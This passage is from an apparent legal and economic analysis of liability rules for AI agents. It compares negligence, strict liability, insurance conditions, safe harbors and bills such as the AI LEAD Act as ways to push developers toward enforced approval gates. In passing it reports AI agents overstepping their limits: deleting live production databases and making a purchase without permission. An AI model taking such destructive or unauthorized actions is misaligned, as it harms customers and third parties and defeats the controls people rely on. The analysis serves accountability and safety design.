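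Shavell's two rules also differ once the developer has installed the gate. Under negligence, the developer pays none of the remaining $20,000, so liability gives it no reason to reduce that loss further. Under strict liability, it still pays, so it would benefit from training the model to obey more reliably or from not selling the agent for jobs that are too risky even with a gate. This is an advantage of applying strict liability to AI agents, because it rewards better training without requiring a claimant to prove what the developer should have done differently.

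### Insolvency, weak evidence and divided responsibility

These thresholds assume that the developer can pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that companies with few assets take too little care because they can't lose more than they own. If an agent developer has only $50,000, it loses $50,000 on a $200,000 claim. Under strict liability, the gate then saves it $45,000 a year, which is less than the gate costs. The developer would need about $67,000 in assets for the gate to be worthwhile, or $60,000 under negligence, because installing the gate would then remove its liability altogether.

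The incentive is also weaker when victims can't prove their case. If only one in five wins under a negligence rule, a developer that leaves out the gate pays $40,000 a year in damages and keeps the $60,000. Strict liability makes cases easier to win, but a victim still has to notice the loss, trace it to the agent and pay a lawyer. If only 30% of victims do all this, a fully responsible developer will act as if its share were 30% and leave out the gate.

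Haykel identifies a related problem with comparative fault. In the 33 states where claimants recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, a developer that thinks juries will put most of the blame on deployers expects to pay those deployers nothing, rather than a reduced amount.

Splitting the loss among several companies can also leave none of them with a reason to act. If the four companies bore the same shares under strict liability as in the earlier example of a $300,000 loss (10%, 40%, 20% and 30%), only the agent developer, with 40%, would gain by paying for the gate. If each company bore 25%, the gate would save each one $45,000 a year, less than its cost, so none would pay for it alone, although together they would save $180,000. They could agree by contract to share the cost, but a model developer may not know which tool providers an agent uses.

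A negligence rule has an advantage here because a company that took reasonable care owes no share of the loss. If three of the four companies were careful, the fourth may owe the entire loss. But if all four were careless, each can expect the others to pay part of it.

Making the developer pay for all losses gives the deployer less reason to limit the permissions on its access tokens or keep backups. IMDA's working group raised this concern about strict liability. The usual solution is to let the developer argue that the deployer was partly at fault, which brings back some of the disputes that strict liability was meant to avoid.

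### What different reforms would do

Legislators can change these incentives in several ways:

| Reform | How it could lead to a gate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Rewards any control that reduces losses | Has little effect on companies that can't pay |
| Presumption of defect where an irreversible action lacks a gate | Makes it more likely that the developer loses in court | Encourages gates built only to defeat the presumption |
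| Safe harbor for audited controls | Offers protection from lawsuits in return for the control | Worth little to a company that faced few lawsuits anyway |
| No-fault fund | Only if companies with gates contribute less | A flat contribution rewards nobody for being careful |
| Limits on disclaimers | Restores liability that a contract had removed | Doesn't help outsiders who have no claim |
| Insurance terms | Makes the gate a condition of cover or a lower premium | The insurer needs to be able to measure the risk |

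Haykel proposes that the developer be presumed liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut this presumption by showing that it had followed the standards or, where none existed, that it had reasonable safeguards.

A narrower law could presume a defect whenever an agent can do something irreversible without an enforced control. In the example, the developer would change its decision if this presumption raised its chance of losing in court from 20% to 40%. Such a law would be difficult to draft, because sending an email is irreversible and an email agent that needed approval for every message would be nearly useless. The law would have to accept other controls, such as a list of approved recipients or a short delay before sending.

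Safe harbors instead reward developers with legal protection. Under California's SB 813, which Haykel discusses, private organizations chartered by the state's attorney general would audit developers, and certified developers would have a defense in suits over injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals use their products, if the developers publish detailed documentation and don't act recklessly.

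Haykel has several doubts about this approach. Auditors who compete for developers' fees may compete by being lenient, a rigorous audit can be out of date within weeks, and the attorney general may not have the expertise to notice. He also cites the case of a *Washington Post* reporter whose OpenAI Operator agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. OpenAI had included a safeguard against such purchases, but according to Operator's system card, it relied on training the model to ask first. An auditor who recorded "asks before buying" as a control would have approved something that depended on the model's compliance, just as a prompt does.

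A safe harbor could also protect developers only from claims by the customers who chose the agent, which Haykel suggests as one option. This suits the PocketOS problem better than full immunity because third parties would keep any claims they had.

A no-fault fund would pay victims without deciding who was to blame. The federal program for vaccine injuries has paid more than $4 billion this way. But nobody has the loss data needed to set contributions for AI agents, and companies with the safest agents might refuse to join a voluntary fund that made them subsidize the others. Haykel's more promising model is the federal oil spill fund, which pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

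### The AI LEAD Act and other bills in Congress

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It treats AI systems as products and lets claimants sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and defective products. A developer is liable for a defective product even if it "exercised all possible care". The bill counts financial injury as harm, which would remove most of the economic loss problem for the claims it covers. It also makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, and a $12,000 cap on a $200,000 loss would be an obvious candidate.

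Businesses might not be able to sue under the Act, however. The headings of the liability sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but section 301 gives the right to sue only to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The bill defines "person" to include corporations, so the word "individual" looks deliberate. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the US Supreme Court read the same word in another statute to exclude organizations. On that reading, a company that lost its database couldn't sue.

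The bill puts most of the pressure on developers. A deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and a deployer that leaves a powerful token in an unrelated file has done neither. That deployer might still face a negligence claim under state law, because the bill overrides only state laws that conflict with it. Deployers would also have to choose their suppliers more carefully, since under section 302 a deployer can be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

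The bill has made little progress. The wtfvote.us page *AI LEAD Act* lists its latest action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Senator Peter Welch became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but there were no reports of a vote by early December. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a broader Senate bill with similar liability provisions and a new duty of care for chatbots.

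The hacking incidents of summer 2026 led to narrower proposals. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Hawley wants to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. His bill with Senator Chris Murphy covers civil and criminal liability for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that used a prompt where a gate was practical may have been merely careless, so a recklessness standard would put little pressure on it. At the same hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

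Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Depending on its final wording, the bill could help businesses like PocketOS's customers, which are in the worst position under existing law.

Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode California's AB 316, defendants there could again argue that the AI acted alone.

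### Insurance as a source of rules

Insurers could require gates without waiting for a court or Congress. A company with liability insurance doesn't pay most claims itself, so it has less reason to be careful. It has more reason if its premium depends on its controls. In the example, a developer liable for the whole loss would install the gate if that cut its annual premium by more than $60,000. An insurer could offer that discount because the gate would reduce its expected claims by $180,000.

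Cyber insurance shows how insurers can push firms to adopt enforced controls. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to insist on multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because its customer, International Control Services, had overstated how widely it used this protection. The two sides soon agreed to rescind the policy. An insurer covering an AI agent could similarly ask whether software outside the model holds every deletion for approval, and refuse to pay if the answer was false.

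So far, though, many insurers have preferred to avoid AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering claims over almost any use of AI, for policies that insure directors and professional errors. Standard general liability policies have long excluded damage to electronic data, so exclusions in professional and cyber policies matter more for a deleted database. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to build a market for AI insurance.

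An insurance exclusion has mixed effects on safety. A large company that can't insure a risk has to bear it and may add controls. A start-up with few assets may carry on as before, because a large claim would bankrupt it whether or not it had added controls. Without insurance, its victims would also recover less.

Some newer insurers tie cover to a technical standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes restricting unsafe tool calls and having third parties test those restrictions. Insurers who rely on such a standard need to check whether a developer's restriction is in the prompt or in the software. They may not do this well, because insurers generally may not do much to make their customers safer, as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*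 (2022).

### Changes that companies made without a judgment

The best-known agent developers and tool providers to lose customers' data changed their products without a court order. Fortune reported in July 2025, the same month as Lemkin's loss, that Replit was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system, and building a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Separating the databases was a good choice because a similar change stopped every deletion of live data when Wang and colleagues recreated the incident. Railway also changed its service after the PocketOS deletion became public.

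Other companies have reacted to publicity in the same way. Haykel lists five incidents to show why the law needs to address AI agents, and in three, the company responded quickly without a judgment. Amazon updated Alexa after it suggested that a child touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. A Chevrolet dealership switched off a chatbot that had "agreed" to sell a $70,000 car for $1, and new safeguards followed. Cursor apologized, issued refunds and promised to label AI replies after its support chatbot invented a policy and customers canceled. Only the Air Canada incident led to a judgment, and the award was too small to change an airline's behavior.

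These responses are good evidence that reputation matters, but they don't show that liability is unnecessary. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, and the companies acted only after the harm was done. These incidents also made the news, whereas a near miss that a company never reports puts no pressure on its supplier. Outsiders like the car-rental businesses may never learn which agent caused their problem.

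Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence reduces the legal risk of making repairs. A claimant generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the original design was defective, so if Railway fixed its API, PocketOS couldn't use the fix that way in federal court. California's version of the rule is narrower. The state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict liability claims.

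Ryan Calo expects courts to apply negligence rather than strict liability to AI makers. He told Axios that negligence can still push companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The model supports this if claimants have a reasonable chance of winning. But other pressures have also shaped computer security, including insurers' conditions and laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that such laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%, a useful but modest effect.

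### Evidence from other industries

Studies of other products offer only limited evidence that liability makes them safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell reviewed the research and found little statistical evidence that product liability had reduced accidents. They argue that market pressure and regulation already do much to make widely sold products safe, while lawsuits are expensive. Goldberg and Zipursky disagreed in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), partly because few good studies exist. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for AI agents, because agents face little safety regulation and customers don't know how often they fail.

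Liability's effect on companies' choice of controls seems to depend on whether careful companies pay less. American employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and larger employers' insurance premiums depend on their safety records. Moore and Viscusi estimated in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989) that without this system, deaths at work would be more than a fifth higher. By contrast, Cohen and Dehejia found in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004) that no-fault car insurance laws, which reduced drivers' liability, led to more deaths. A no-fault fund for AI agents should therefore charge companies according to the controls they use and the losses they cause.

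Evidence from small aircraft suggests that manufacturer liability can also make users less careful. A 1994 federal law largely protects manufacturers from lawsuits over a plane once it is 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok found that planes became less likely to crash after that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. The comparison with agents is imperfect, since a pilot risks death and a deployer usually risks money. But the finding is a reason to keep comparative fault, so that a deployer with no backups still bears part of its loss.

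Publicity alone can also change designs. Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) found that companies filed more patents for technology that reduces radiation doses after news reports in 2009 that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. This resembles what happened at Replit and Railway.

### Gates that satisfy a court but prevent little

If a court or an auditor asks only whether a gate exists, a company has a reason to install the cheapest one. Suppose a $5,000 gate sends approval requests that nobody reads, and prevents only 10% of losses. If it satisfies the duty of care, a developer under negligence will choose it over the $60,000 gate and pay no damages, although $180,000 in annual losses remain. Under strict liability, a developer held fully responsible for the losses would pay $185,000 a year with the cheap gate, including damages, and $80,000 with the better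 one. This is a strong argument for strict liability, or at least for courts to ask how well a gate works.

Approval fatigue can make a worthwhile gate cost more than it saves. If tired reviewers approve four out of five of the dangerous requests that the $60,000 gate holds, it saves $36,000 a year instead of $180,000. IMDA's working group acknowledged that meaningful human review becomes harder as agents get faster and their work more complex, and suggested keeping human approval for significant decisions and monitoring the rest. A liability rule can encourage this by giving credit for narrower tokens and delays as well as approvals. Otherwise, cautious lawyers may demand approval for everything, and the agent will be much less useful to customers until they switch the approvals off.

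Some of these reforms would cost small companies more per customer than large companies. A $100,000 audit costs $1 per customer for a company with 100,000 customers, but $100 per customer for one with 1,000. A safe harbor that only large companies could afford would leave the rest unprotected, and a start-up that can't afford either the audit or the damages may skip the audit and risk liability.

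Developers of open-weight models can't install a gate in software that somebody else writes. The AI LEAD Act protects them from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But its definition of a developer covers anyone who designs or codes an AI system, and unlike the EU's Directive, it has no exemption for free software.

The medical implant industry in the early 1990s shows the danger of making suppliers pay for other companies' designs. After a small maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them. DuPont mostly won, but its defense was expensive, and large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in implants then fell sharply. The component rule reduces this risk for model developers, although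 they might still have to pay lawyers to show that it applies.

### When writing a rule becomes a legal risk

A written restriction can also hurt the company that wrote it. A prompt that includes "never delete data without asking" is evidence that the company foresaw unwanted deletions, and a claimant will ask why it didn't use software to prevent them. If the rule raises the chance of losing in court from 20% to 35%, a developer in the example could install the gate, which the law should encourage, or delete the rule at no cost.

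Deleting the rule would usually be a mistake. Sellers' documentation and news reports already prove they knew about the risk, so deleting it would conceal little. The rule also prevents some violations, and a company that neither wrote a rule nor installed a control would look even more careless. But a lawyer might advise a client to keep its rules vague, which would make them less effective.

The same fear can discourage companies from testing their agents or reporting incidents. The Trump administration has supported both relying on liability and easing it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks favored existing liability law over new rules. A month later, the president's AI task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability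 for at least 12 months, because the threat of enforcement might stop companies from sharing information. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this to an official who asked not to be named. The request concerned enforcement by agencies, not private lawsuits.

Congress could keep companies' incident reports from being used against them in lawsuits and still leave the companies liable for the harm. In 2005, it made many of hospitals' internal reports about medical errors confidential but let patients sue using the ordinary medical records. Under a similar law for AI agents, a claimant could still obtain the prompt and the tool logs, while a developer could tell a regulator about a near miss without creating evidence for a lawsuit.
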